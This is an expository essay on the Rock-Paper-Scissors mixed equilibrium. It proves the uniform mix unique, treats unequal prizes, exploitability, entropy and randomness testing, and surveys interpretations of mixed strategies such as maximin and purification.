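# The mixed equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors and why bounded players find it hard to randomise

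## The game, its payoffs and its only equilibrium

Rock-Paper-Scissors is a hand game for two players. On a shared count, both players simultaneously show a fist (rock), a flat hand (paper) or two extended fingers (scissors). Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and matching hands tie. People mostly use the game to settle small disputes. Game theorists, who study choices whose results also depend on other people's choices, use it as one of their simplest examples of a contest in which a predictable player loses.

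According to game theory, each player should choose rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, independently of anything the opponent can see. Proving this takes a few lines of algebra. Acting on it is much harder for people, learning programs and language models, and they do not all fail at the same point.

### Payoffs and pure strategies

Two players, Alice and Bob, each score 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The table gives Alice's payoff for each pair of moves.

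| | Bob: rock | Bob: paper | Bob: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Alice: paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Alice: scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Bob's payoff in each cell is the negative of Alice's. The game is therefore zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. It is also symmetric, meaning that Alice and Bob would face the same problem if they swapped places. The proof below relies on both properties.

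In a single round of Rock-Paper-Scissors, a pure strategy is to play one move with certainty, so each player has three pure strategies. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. Paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy earns that player the most when the others keep theirs fixed. In a two-player game such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other.

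No pair of pure strategies meets that condition. If Alice plays rock, Bob's best response is paper. Alice's best response to paper is scissors, and Bob's best response to scissors is rock. Alice then switches to paper, Bob to scissors, and Alice back to rock, so the cycle repeats after six replies without reaching a pair of moves that both players would keep. Checking the nine cells of the table gives the same result. In the three ties, either player could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by switching to the move that beats the opponent's. In the other six cells, the loser could raise theirs from −1 to 1 in the same way.

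### Mixed strategies and the proof

The solution is to let each player use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over moves from which the player draws the actual move. John von Neumann (1928) described this with an urn in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Games of Strategy"), according to Kjeldsen's (2001) historical study, *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. The player chooses the probabilities, draws a number from an urn that contains the numbers in those proportions, and plays the move that number stands for. A pure strategy is the special case in which every number in the urn is the same.

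When moves are random, players compare strategies by expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If Alice plays rock half the time and paper half the time while Bob always plays paper, she loses 1 in half the rounds and ties the rest, so her expected payoff is −1/2. The expected payoff of a mix is an average of the expected payoffs of its moves, so it can never exceed that of the best move. To find out whether a player can gain by changing strategy, it is therefore enough to check the pure strategies, as Nash proved for games in general.

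The uniform mix is the mixed strategy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Whatever move the opponent makes, it wins a third of the time, ties a third and loses a third, so its expected payoff is 0. If Alice and Bob both play it, neither can gain by switching, because every other strategy also earns 0 against it, so the pair is an equilibrium.

That leaves open whether there are others. There are none, and the argument has three steps.

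1. *Both players earn exactly 0 in any equilibrium.* A strategy that plays against a copy of itself earns 0 on average, since the two sides are equally likely to win. Alice could always copy Bob's mix, so in equilibrium she must be earning at least 0. Bob could copy hers, so he must be earning at least 0 as well. Their payoffs sum to 0, which leaves 0 for each. Game theorists call this number the value of the game.

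2. *An equilibrium mix earns at least 0 against every pure move.* Suppose Alice's mix earned less than 0 against, say, paper. Bob could switch to paper and earn more than 0, which is more than he gets in equilibrium. His equilibrium strategy would then not be a best response, a contradiction.

3. *Only the uniform mix does that.* Write R, P and S for the probabilities that Alice gives to rock, paper and scissors. Against rock her paper wins and her scissors lose, so she earns P − S. Against paper she earns S − R, and against scissors R − P. By step 2,

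   P − S ≥ 0, S − R ≥ 0, R − P ≥ 0.

The three left-hand sides sum to 0, because each letter appears once with a plus and once with a minus. None of them is negative, so each must be 0. So P = S = R, and since the probabilities sum to 1, each is one third.

The same steps apply to Bob. The inequalities in step 3 are another form of the circle of best responses. Paper must have at least as much weight as scissors, scissors at least as much as rock, and rock at least as much as paper, so all three weights must be equal.

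This solves the game for a single round. Over many rounds, the players also have to keep each draw independent of earlier ones, which brings its own difficulties.

### What von Neumann and Nash proved

In 1921, before game theory had its main theorems, the French mathematician Émile Borel asked whether a player in a symmetric two-player game could find a mix of moves that gives an even chance of winning no matter what the opponent does. Kjeldsen reports that Borel worked out the case of three pure strategies and found that the player could. Nakayama's *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games* describes the game Borel studied as an extended form of Paper, Stone, Scissors. Borel expected that no such mix would be available when players had more moves. Two years later he found that there was one with five moves, but he still doubted that this would hold for larger games.

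Von Neumann removed the doubt in a 1928 paper with his minimax theorem, which covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Each such game has a number called its value. One player has a mix that secures at least this much on average against any strategy, and the other has a mix that concedes no more than this on average.

Rock-Paper-Scissors shows why the theorem needs mixed strategies. If Alice had to announce her move before Bob chose his, the best she could get would be −1, whereas she could get 1 if Bob announced first, a difference of 2 points. If the players announce only their probabilities and keep the draw secret, this difference disappears, and Alice can guarantee an average of 0 by playing the uniform mix, whether she announces first or second. Kjeldsen notes a common criticism that a solution built on the worst case is too defensive. The criticism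 has some force here, because the uniform mix averages 0 even against somebody who throws rock every time.

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) extended von Neumann's theorem to games with any number of players and any payoffs, proving that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. The proof maps each set of strategies, one for each player, to the best responses against it, then uses a theorem from topology to show that some set must be among the best responses to itself. Nash pointed out that for two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem, and each player has the same expected payoff in every equilibrium. The paper therefore adds nothing to von Neumann's theorem for Rock-Paper-Scissors.

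In his longer 1951 paper, Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the payoff table stays the same if both players rename rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock. The uniform mix is the only one that this renaming leaves unchanged, so it must be an equilibrium, and we can show this without computing any payoffs. The symmetry argument does not rule out other, non-uniform equilibria, so proving uniqueness still requires the inequalities.

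### Unequal prizes

The symmetry between the moves makes the standard game a slightly misleading example, because equal weights look like the obvious choice for reasons that have nothing to do with the opponent. Different prizes for different wins bring out what actually fixes the probabilities. Let a win with rock pay *a*, a win with paper *b* and a win with scissors *c*, all positive, with the loser paying the winner each time. Alice's payoffs become:

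| | Bob: rock | Bob: paper | Bob: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: rock** | 0 | −*b* | *a* |
| **Alice: paper** | *b* | 0 | −*c* |
| **Alice: scissors** | −*a* | *c* | 0 |

The players can still swap seats, and the game is still zero-sum, so steps 1 and 2 hold as before. An equilibrium mix must satisfy

*b*P − *a*S ≥ 0, *c*S − *b*R ≥ 0, *a*R − *c*P ≥ 0.

These no longer sum to 0 as they stand. Multiply the inequality for Bob's rock by *c*, the one for his paper by *a* and the one for his scissors by *b*, and they do. All three are then equalities, and solving them gives

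R : P : S = *c* : *a* : *b*.

In equilibrium, each move's probability is proportional to the prize for winning with the move it beats. Paper beats rock, so paper's probability depends on rock's prize, *a*. With *a* = 2 and the other prizes at 1, the equilibrium mix is 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors. Doubling the prize for winning with rock therefore makes both players throw rock less often, and paper is the only move they throw more often. Wins with rock decide one round in eight, down from two in nine in the standard game.

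With the new prize for winning with rock, Alice needs to play more paper, though most people would probably first guess more rock. If she kept to equal thirds, Bob could throw rock every round, winning 2 from her scissors a third of the time and losing 1 to her paper a third of the time, for an average gain of 1/3. She plays just enough paper to remove that gain when she throws rock 1/4 of the time, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4. Bob then averages 0 with every throw. With rock, he wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 1 half the time. With paper, he wins 1 and loses 1 equally often. With scissors, he wins 1 half the time and loses 2 a quarter of the time.

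The general reason is that in every equilibrium, as Nash showed, a player's mix includes only moves that earn the maximum against what the others are doing. If Bob mixes all three moves, they must all earn him the same. What each move earns him depends on Alice's probabilities and his own payoffs, not on Alice's payoffs. So Alice's equilibrium probabilities are the ones that make Bob's three moves earn him the same, and Bob's are determined by her payoffs in the same way.

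Each player's equilibrium mix depends on the opponent's payoffs, but this is hard to see in a zero-sum game, where any change to Alice's payoffs also changes Bob's. Suppose instead that, in the standard game, a sponsor gives Alice one extra point whenever she wins with rock, and Bob's payoffs stay the same. The mix that makes Bob indifferent is then also the same, so Alice still plays each move 1/3 of the time. Bob now plays rock 1/3 of the time, paper 5/12 and scissors 1/4. He plays scissors less often because it loses to rock, and with this mix each of Alice's three moves earns her an average of 1/12 of a point per round.

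Alice's three moves earn the same as long as Bob keeps to his mix, so she would lose nothing by throwing rock every round. The equilibrium conditions don't give her a reason to keep mixing.

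## What unpredictable play requires and what a pattern costs

If Alice throws rock every round and Bob notices, he can switch to paper and win a point from her each round. Game theorists measure this risk by a strategy's exploitability. In the standard game, where every win is again worth 1 point, this is the average payoff per round that a best-responding opponent can win against the strategy.

### The price of unequal frequencies

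Suppose Alice draws every move independently, throwing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. If Bob replies with paper, he beats her rock and loses to her scissors, so he earns *r* − *s* on average. His scissors earn *p* − *r* and his rock earns *s* − *p*. He picks the best of the three:

exploitability = the largest of *r* − *s*, *p* − *r* and *s* − *p*.

These are the differences in the uniqueness proof with their signs reversed, so the largest is 0 for the uniform mix and positive for any other. If Alice throws 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, Bob gains an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round by throwing paper. If she throws 40% rock and 30% each of paper and scissors, he gains 0.10.

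Bob's best response also depends on which move Alice throws least. If she throws 40% rock, 35% paper and 25% scissors, Bob's paper earns 0.15 a round. If she throws 40% rock, 25% paper and 35% scissors, his paper earns only 0.05 because it loses to scissors more often. Rock then earns him 0.10, so his best response is rock, which is also the move Alice throws most.

Exploitability is closely related to total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each move. The 50/25/25 mix differs from equal thirds by 1/6, 1/12 and 1/12, so its distance is 1/6.

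A strategy's exploitability is at most 2*d*, where *d* is this distance. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the amounts by which Alice's overplayed moves exceed one third add up to *d*, and so do the amounts by which her underplayed moves fall short of it. So *r* is at most *d* above one third, *s* is at most *d* below it, and *r* − *s* is at most 2*d*. The same bound holds for the other two differences.

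Exploitability is also at least *d*. With three moves, either one move accounts for all the excess above one third or one accounts for all the shortfall below it. If only rock is above one third, Bob earns at least *d* by playing paper, because scissors are no more than one third. If only scissors are below one third, paper still earns him at least *d*, because rock is at least one third. The other cases are the same with the moves renamed. Both limits are attainable. Starting from equal thirds, Bob can win an average of 0.2 a round if Alice shifts 0.1 of probability from scissors to rock, but only 0.1 if she shifts it from paper to rock.

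Papers define this measure differently, so their figures may not be comparable. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) subtracts a strategy's worst-case payoff from the value of the game. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) subtracts the opponent's equilibrium payoff from the opponent's best-response payoff. Both definitions agree with the formula above because the value of Rock-Paper-Scissors is 0. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages over the two players to give one figure for a pair of strategies. If Alice plays 50/25/25 and Bob plays the uniform mix, that figure is 1/8, half of what Bob could win from her on average by playing a best response.

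### Equal frequencies, independence and privacy

The formula assumes independent draws: Alice's probabilities do not change with earlier moves or results. If they do change, she can be exploited even when she plays each move equally often. Suppose she cycles through rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order. Each move makes up a third of her play, so the formula gives an exploitability of 0, but Bob wins every round once he spots the order. Fourmilab's *HotBits Pseudorandom Generator*, a web page on testing random data, gives a binary equivalent: the sequence 010101… looks perfectly random if judged only by its count of ones and zeros.

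A looser pattern is expensive too. Suppose Alice never throws the same move twice running but otherwise chooses at random. In the long run she still throws each move a third of the time. After she has thrown rock, however, Bob knows that her next move is paper or scissors, with probability one half each. His options are:

- rock, which loses to paper half the time and beats scissors half the time, for an average of 0;
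- paper, which ties half the time and loses half the time, for −1/2;
- scissors, which win half the time and tie half the time, for +1/2.

So he throws scissors, the move that Alice's last throw would have beaten. If he follows this rule after every round, he never loses, and he wins half a point a round on average, twice what the 50/25/25 mix would give him. People who try to act randomly often have a milder aversion to repeating, and they lose less. If Alice repeats with probability *q*, below one third, and splits the rest equally, she loses an average of (1 − 3*q*)/2 points a round. If she repeats a quarter of the time instead of a third, she loses an eighth of a point a round.

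Forcing the three moves to come up equally often makes a player easier to predict. Say Alice writes each move on its own card, shuffles the three cards, plays them in order and then reshuffles. Bob cannot predict the first card. He can win half a point on average from the second, and he knows the third for certain, so he averages (0 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 1/2 point a round. Independent draws usually give uneven counts. In 30 rounds of the uniform mix, the chance of getting exactly ten of each move is less than 3%.

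Equally frequent, independent moves are no use if the opponent can see each one before responding. *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes a robot hand at the University of Tokyo that wins every round against a human. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Robot Always Wins Rock-Paper-Scissors*, high-speed cameras let the robot recognise which shape the opponent's hand is forming. Alice could choose every move by rolling a fair die in secret and still lose every round, because the robot can identify her move from her fingers before it has to show its own.

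Privacy can also fail without a physical giveaway. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that stretches a short starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the seed and the algorithm can predict the output completely, as Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) warn in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

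### The exact requirement

To be unpredictable, Alice's next move must be rock, paper or scissors with probability one third each, given everything Bob can observe before he commits to a move. This condition covers frequency, independence and privacy. What Bob can observe includes the moves and results so far, Alice's hand and face, and any list or program of hers he has obtained.

If the condition holds, Bob averages 0 in every round whatever he does. If it fails after something he might observe, he can play his best response when he observes it and the uniform mix the rest of the time. He averages more than 0 when he plays the best response and exactly 0 otherwise, so Alice's strategy is exploitable.

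Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) proved a general version for matches with a fixed number of rounds in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* In any equilibrium of a repeated two-player zero-sum game, the players play a single-round equilibrium after every history of moves that can arise. Rock-Paper-Scissors has only one single-round equilibrium, so in round 50 both players must use the uniform mix, whatever happened in the first 49.

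Alice's moves need to be unpredictable only to Bob. She can roll a die at home to choose a hundred moves, write them down and bring the list to the match. She then knows every move she will play, but she still meets the requirement as long as Bob cannot see the list or work out what is on it.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that probability. A fair coin toss has one bit, and three equally likely moves have log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, the maximum for a choice among three moves. To be fully unpredictable, each of Alice's moves must leave Bob with about 1.585 bits of uncertainty, even after he considers everything he has seen. A match of 100 rounds requires about 158.5 bits. The table shows the average entropy per round for an opponent who knows Alice's method and remembers her moves.

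| Alice's play | Long-run frequencies | Entropy per round (bits) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mix, independent draws | equal | 1.585 | 0 |
| 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors | unequal | 1.571 | 1/10 |
| 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | unequal | 1.500 | 1/4 |
| Never repeats, otherwise random | equal | 1.000 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper, no scissors | unequal | 0.918 | 1/3 |
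| Three shuffled cards | equal | 0.862 | 1/2 |
| Fixed cycle | equal | 0 | 1 |

Only the uniform mix has maximum entropy, but for other ways of playing, entropy is a poor guide to how many points a player loses. The 40/30/30 mix has an entropy less than 1% below that of the uniform mix, yet it loses a tenth of a point a round. A player who mixes only rock and paper, in the ratio 1 to 2, has less entropy than one who never repeats a move, yet loses less. Against the rock and paper player, Bob's scissors beat paper but lose to rock, and his paper beats rock but only ties with paper.

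Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, calculated how much a player loses by having too little randomness for a whole match. They studied a simpler game than Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which two players show heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match while the other wins a point if they differ. Equilibrium play takes one random bit a round. A player with only 90% of the bits needed for the match loses, on average, at least a tenth of a point a round to an opponent who knows the player's method and has unlimited computing power.

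The opponent lists every sequence of moves that the player's random bits could produce. In each round, the opponent predicts the move that most of the remaining sequences have for that round, then crosses off the sequences that the actual move rules out. A correct prediction scores a point, while a wrong one loses a point but eliminates at least half the list. A player with too few random bits starts with a short list, which limits how many wrong predictions the opponent can make. Hubáček and colleagues extended the result to every two-player zero-sum game that requires mixing. In these games, a player who falls short of the required entropy by a fixed fraction loses at least a fixed amount per round. Listing the sequences for a long match takes an impractical amount of computation, so a short secret seed can be enough against real opponents.

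### How slowly a bias shows

An opponent who does not know Alice's method has to infer it from her moves, and small biases take many rounds to detect. Suppose Bob wants to tell whether she throws rock 40% of the time or a third of the time. He chooses a test with 5% significance and 80% power. It wrongly flags a player whose true rate is one third only one time in twenty, and detects a player whose true rate is 40% four times in five.

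If a player throws rock a third of the time, the share of rock over *n* rounds has a standard deviation of √(2/(9*n*)), or about 2.4 percentage points after 400 rounds. Bob flags a player as biased when the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 1/3, which on the high side means above about 38%. He therefore needs roughly 400 rounds to have an 80% chance of catching a player who really throws 40% rock. After 100 rounds, the upper threshold would be nearly 43%, and he would catch that player only about 30% of the time.

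The number of rounds needed to detect a bias grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. At the same significance and power, it takes about 65 rounds to detect a player who throws rock 50% of the time and about 6,300 to detect one who throws it 35% of the time.

This protects Alice less than it may seem to, because Bob can start throwing paper as soon as he suspects that she favours rock, without waiting for proof. If she is playing the uniform mix, his expected score is 0, as it would be with any other move. If she plays 40/30/30, he can expect to gain 40 points over 400 rounds, give or take about 17 for luck. His main risk is that Alice notices all the paper and starts throwing scissors.

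Some patterns in the order of moves can be detected much faster, if the opponent looks for them. A player using the uniform mix avoids a repeat with probability 2/3 each time, so the chance of nine rounds without one is (2/3)⁸, just under 4%. After nine such rounds, Bob can reasonably suspect that his opponent never repeats a move. He would not detect this by only counting how often she throws each move, even over nine thousand rounds.

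### What tests of randomness can establish

Passing a randomness test is weaker evidence than failing one. Rukhin and colleagues explain that a tester chooses the false-alarm rate, but there is no single rate of missed patterns, because a sequence can be non-random in infinitely many ways and each has its own chance of going undetected. For any one kind of pattern, fixing two of the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the sequence length determines the third. A test that uses a short sequence and rarely gives false alarms must therefore miss most small biases.

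Showing that a player is nearly unexploitable takes far more data than detecting a bad one. If Alice's draws are independent, Bob needs about 25,600 rounds to estimate the gap between her rates of rock and scissors to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If he drops that assumption, he has to check her frequencies separately after each situation she might react to, because she could favour a different move in each and still play all three equally often overall. Playing the favoured move 40% of the time would give away a tenth of a point in every round. The last round can have gone nine ways, so looking for a tilt of that size after each of them takes at least 9 × 400 = 3,600 rounds. The last two rounds can have gone 81 ways, which raises the minimum to 32,400.

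Kendall and Babington Smith proposed four tests of randomness in the late 1930s, according to *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* (Saarinen, 2022), a critique of NIST's manual and a similar Chinese standard. The frequency test counts how often each symbol appears. The other three depend on the order of the symbols. The serial test counts adjacent pairs, the poker test counts combinations within short blocks, and the gap test measures how long a symbol takes to return.

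Over 100 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors, such tests can distinguish players that a frequency count cannot. A run is an unbroken stretch of the same move, and the uniform mix produces 67 runs on average. The fixed cycle and the never-repeating player both produce 100, about seven standard deviations above that average. Counting transitions (which move follows which) distinguishes these two. Under the uniform mix, each of the nine possible transitions should occur about 11 times. The never-repeating player uses only six of them, and the cycle uses only three.

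Counting transitions can also mislead. A player could keep repeating these nine moves: rock, rock, paper, rock, scissors, paper, paper, scissors, scissors. Every move appears equally often, and so does every transition, including repeats of the same move. But any two consecutive moves determine the next one, so an opponent who remembers the last two moves wins every round. A tester would have to count groups of three to detect the pattern, and a longer loop could pass that test too.

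Compression can detect a pattern that nobody has specified in advance. A program that shortens files by finding repetition can reduce this loop to nine moves and an instruction to repeat them. In principle, it can also shrink the record of a player who never makes the same move twice in a row by over a third, from 1.585 bits a round to 1. Rukhin and colleagues include a related test, devised by Ueli Maurer, which measures the distances between matching blocks. They recommend at least 387,840 bits for it, about as much randomness as 245,000 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors, whereas 100 bits are enough for their frequency and runs tests.

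Running more tests on more data still cannot establish that a sequence is private. The NIST manual uses the binary digits of the mathematical constant *e* as a worked example, and they pass its tests. A player who took moves from them would look random to a statistician but lose every round to an opponent who recognised the digits. Saarinen points out that several of the manual's reference generators have the same weakness. One of them computes each new bit from the previous bit and the bit 127 places back. Its output passes the tests, but anyone who has seen 127 consecutive bits can calculate all the rest. Standard encryption algorithms also pass, even with no secret seed.

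In theory, a complete set of tests would show whether a generator is unpredictable to opponents with realistic computing power. Budinich and Fortnow cite Andrew Yao's 1982 theorem that no feasible program can predict a generator's next bit noticeably better than chance if and only if no feasible test can tell its output from true randomness. But a tester can run only some of those tests. NIST (2022) decided to revise its manual and reject the use of its test suite for assessing cryptographic generators. Saarinen, who wanted the manual withdrawn, recommends examining how a generator works, including where its randomness comes from and whether an outsider could reconstruct its internal state.

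## Why a player should randomise when every move pays the same

Neither player can gain by leaving the uniform mix, but that gives neither of them a reason to stay with it. The difficulty follows from premises that are each hard to deny:

1. If Bob plays the uniform mix, Alice's rock, paper and scissors each earn 0 on average.
2. A mix earns the average of what its moves earn, so every mix Alice could choose also earns 0.
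3. A rational player has a reason to prefer one strategy to another only if she expects it to pay more.
4. Alice therefore has no reason to prefer the uniform mix to throwing rock. If she does play the uniform mix, Bob has no reason to play it either.
5. Yet the game has no equilibrium unless both of them play it.

Randomising can be part of an equilibrium even when every move earns the same, because an equilibrium requires only that no player can earn more by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In a strict equilibrium, a player who changed strategy alone would earn less. No equilibrium in which a player randomises can be strict, in Rock-Paper-Scissors or any other game, because all the moves in the mix earn the same, so the player could switch to any one of them without earning less.

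The puzzle also arises outside games. As Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, under standard decision theory people should pick the option with the highest expected payoff. The theory sometimes permits a coin toss but never requires one. People who toss a coin choose to know less about their own next action, which has no benefit under the theory. Defenders of the equilibrium either reject premise 3 or deny that playing a mixed strategy requires rolling a die.

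### Safety against any opponent

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, treated mixing as protection. Premise 1 supposes that Bob plays the uniform mix, but if Alice doesn't know what he plays, any single move could earn her anything from −1 to 1 on average. The uniform mix averages 0 against every opponent, and no other strategy guarantees as much. Maximin is the rule of choosing the strategy with the best worst case. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) note in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that a player needs to know only her own payoffs to follow it.

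One objection is that a worst case deserves little weight if Alice thinks it unlikely. If she believes that Bob throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, she expects to earn 0.1 a round by playing paper. She gives that up if she rolls a die instead.

But she may not have beliefs that precise. She may only be willing to say that Bob throws each move between 20% and 50% of the time. Rock could then lose her 0.3 a round, if Bob throws 50% paper and 20% scissors, and her other two moves have the same worst case. The uniform mix still earns 0. Zollman discusses a rule from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which ranks options by their lowest expected payoff across all the probabilities a person considers possible. Under that rule, Alice strictly prefers the die to any single move, so premise 3 fails.

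Her preference for the die lasts only until she sees the result. Once she has rolled rock, her worst case is −0.3 again, so by the same rule she should roll again. The same would be true after every roll. To benefit from the die, she has to judge the whole procedure in advance and then play the move she rolls.

Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, raised a related doubt. They noted the general agreement that von Neumann's solution is satisfactory for a game written as a table of payoffs, then gave examples of games played in stages where they found it less convincing. Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, restated their argument with a small poker game. One player gets a high or a low card with equal probability and may raise. In equilibrium this player always raises with a high card and two times in three with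 a low one. If the opponent folds to a raise, they lose 1. If they call, they lose 3 against a high card and win 2 against a low one.

In equilibrium, the opponent folds two times in three and calls otherwise, which loses 1 on average against the equilibrium raiser. Against someone who raises only with high cards, this mix loses 5/3 per raise, while always folding would lose only 1. The guarantee applies to the average over all deals, and it can fail once a player has learnt something during play.

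This doubt mostly doesn't apply to Rock-Paper-Scissors. In a single round, Alice learns nothing before she moves except the result of her own die. In a match she sees the earlier rounds, but whatever happened in them, the uniform mix still guarantees her an average of 0 over the remaining rounds.

The equilibrium mix is also the safest mix here only because the game is zero-sum. The two differ if a sponsor pays Alice alone an extra point for each win with rock. Her equilibrium mix is still equal thirds, which earns her an average of 1/12 of a point a round against Bob's equilibrium mix, but 0 if he always throws rock. If she threw 1/4 rock, 5/12 paper and 1/3 scissors, she would average exactly 1/12 whatever he did.

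It is hard to see why a player should prefer the equilibrium mix, and several leading game theorists did not think she should. Hargreaves Heap and Seven report that John Harsanyi defended maximin in games where it pays as much as the equilibrium, and that Aumann came to a similar view in 1985. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) describes Aumann and Maschler as unsure what to recommend in such a game, but inclined towards maximin. This suggests that the case for the uniform mix in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors also rests more on the payoff it guarantees than on its being an equilibrium.

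### Populations and beliefs

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash described equilibrium as "mass action" in a large population, a reading in which nobody randomises. If a third of the people always throw rock, a third always paper and a third always scissors, anyone who meets a random member of the population faces the uniform mix, earns 0 on average and has no reason to change. Osborne (2004), in *An introduction to game theory*, treats this steady state as equivalent to one in which every individual mixes with the same probabilities.

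According to *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes by Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), anyone who uses this reading must also explain what keeps a third of the crowd on each move. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants who play something else would do worse and die out. In the standard game, mutants who always throw rock do not do worse, because everyone earns 0 on average, whether mutants meet the crowd or each other.

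Osborne and Rubinstein use a version in which a tie pays both players a small amount, *g*. Mutants who always throw rock then earn *g*/3 on average against uniform players and *g* against each other. Uniform players earn only *g*/3 against the mutants, so the mutants do better and spread. A defender can answer that a surplus of rock rewards people who throw paper, which moves the population back toward an even mix, although it can overshoot. The population reading also depends on anonymity, because someone who always throws rock is safe among strangers but loses to anyone who remembers her.

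Robert Aumann (1987) and Aumann and Adam Brandenburger (1995) treated a player's mixed strategy as a description of what the opponent believes that player will do. In a passage that Zollman quotes, Aumann and Brandenburger write that "players do not randomize; each player chooses some definite action". On this view, Alice throws rock for her own reasons, and one third is the probability Bob assigns to her doing so.

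If each player knows the other's beliefs and knows that the other is rational, each must believe that the other is equally likely to throw rock, paper or scissors. Suppose instead that Bob's beliefs made paper his only best move. Alice, knowing this, would throw scissors. If Bob knew her beliefs and knew that she was rational, he would expect scissors and throw rock, which contradicts the assumption that he throws paper. Aumann's 1987 framework also allows the players' moves to be correlated, but in Rock-Paper-Scissors each of Bob's moves must still have probability one third given any signal Alice receives.

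Osborne and Rubinstein object that this reading predicts very little. It predicts only that each player makes a best response to those beliefs, and every move is a best response to an opponent believed equally likely to play rock, paper or scissors. Alice also can't use it to choose a move. Zollman makes the same complaint, but concludes that Alice is protected by Bob's uncertainty about her move, and that her own uncertainty is at most a means of creating his. In one round against a stranger, she may get that protection without doing anything, but over a hundred rounds she needs some way to keep Bob uncertain.

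### Small private preferences

Harsanyi (1973) showed, in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, how a player can always have a definite reason for her move and still look random to everyone else. Game theorists call the argument purification because it replaces mixed strategies with pure ones.

Suppose that before each round Alice has a slight private liking for each move, worth between 0 and 0.01 points to her if she throws it. The three amounts are independent, and every value in the range is equally likely. This time they are 0.002 for rock, 0.007 for paper and 0.004 for scissors. If she expects Bob to throw each move with probability one third, her expected score from the game is 0 whatever she throws, so paper is her best choice by 0.003 points. She throws it without randomising. Exact ties have probability zero, so she almost always has a single best move.

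Bob knows how Alice's likings arise but cannot see them. Each liking is equally likely to be the largest, so he expects her to play rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. He then plays the move he likes most, and Alice expects the same probabilities from him. Neither wants to change strategy, and this stays true even if the likings shrink to a millionth of a point.

The likings don't have to be balanced. If both players' liking for rock ranges from 0.03 to 0.06 points, and their liking for paper and scissors from 0 to 0.03, equal thirds are no longer an equilibrium, because both players would always throw rock against them. In the new equilibrium, paper rises to about 34.3% and scissors fall to about 32.3%, while rock stays close to a third. Against that mix, rock loses 0.02 a round in the game itself, and paper and scissors each gain 0.01. Adding the likings puts all three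 moves in the same range, from 0.01 to 0.04, so each is best about a third of the time. As the likings shrink, the mix approaches equal thirds. Harsanyi proved more generally that in almost every game, players with small private disturbances to their payoffs can come arbitrarily close to any mixed equilibrium while each plays a strictly best pure strategy.

In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argued that theorists cause confusion by explaining the word "strategy" in one way and using it in another, and mixed strategies were one of his examples. Osborne and Rubinstein make three objections to purification. First, people usually give reasons for deliberate choices, so it is odd to make those choices depend on something irrelevant. Second, the resulting behaviour is fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what he had for breakfast, a rise in the price of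 eggs can change how often he makes each decision, so that other people's beliefs about him are no longer correct. Third, anyone who applies the theory should say which private factors determine the players' choices, and few do.

In some games, the objection about irrelevant factors can be answered well. Zollman recalls that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed a poker game in 1949 in which a player has to bluff with some losing hands but not others. Instead of tossing a coin, the player can choose in advance which losing cards to bluff with. The opponent can't see the cards, so the deal supplies the randomness. Rock-Paper-Scissors has no cards, so Alice needs a substitute that is just as private and just as fresh every round. Her mood is a poor one, because if she likes rock all afternoon, Bob may be surprised at first but will expect rock by the tenth throw.

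Zollman argues that purification helps describe how players behave but weakens the case for advising them to randomise, because it shows that they can get the benefits of a mixed strategy without randomising. This is true as long as the opponent has no access to whatever determines their choices.

### What the opponent can find out

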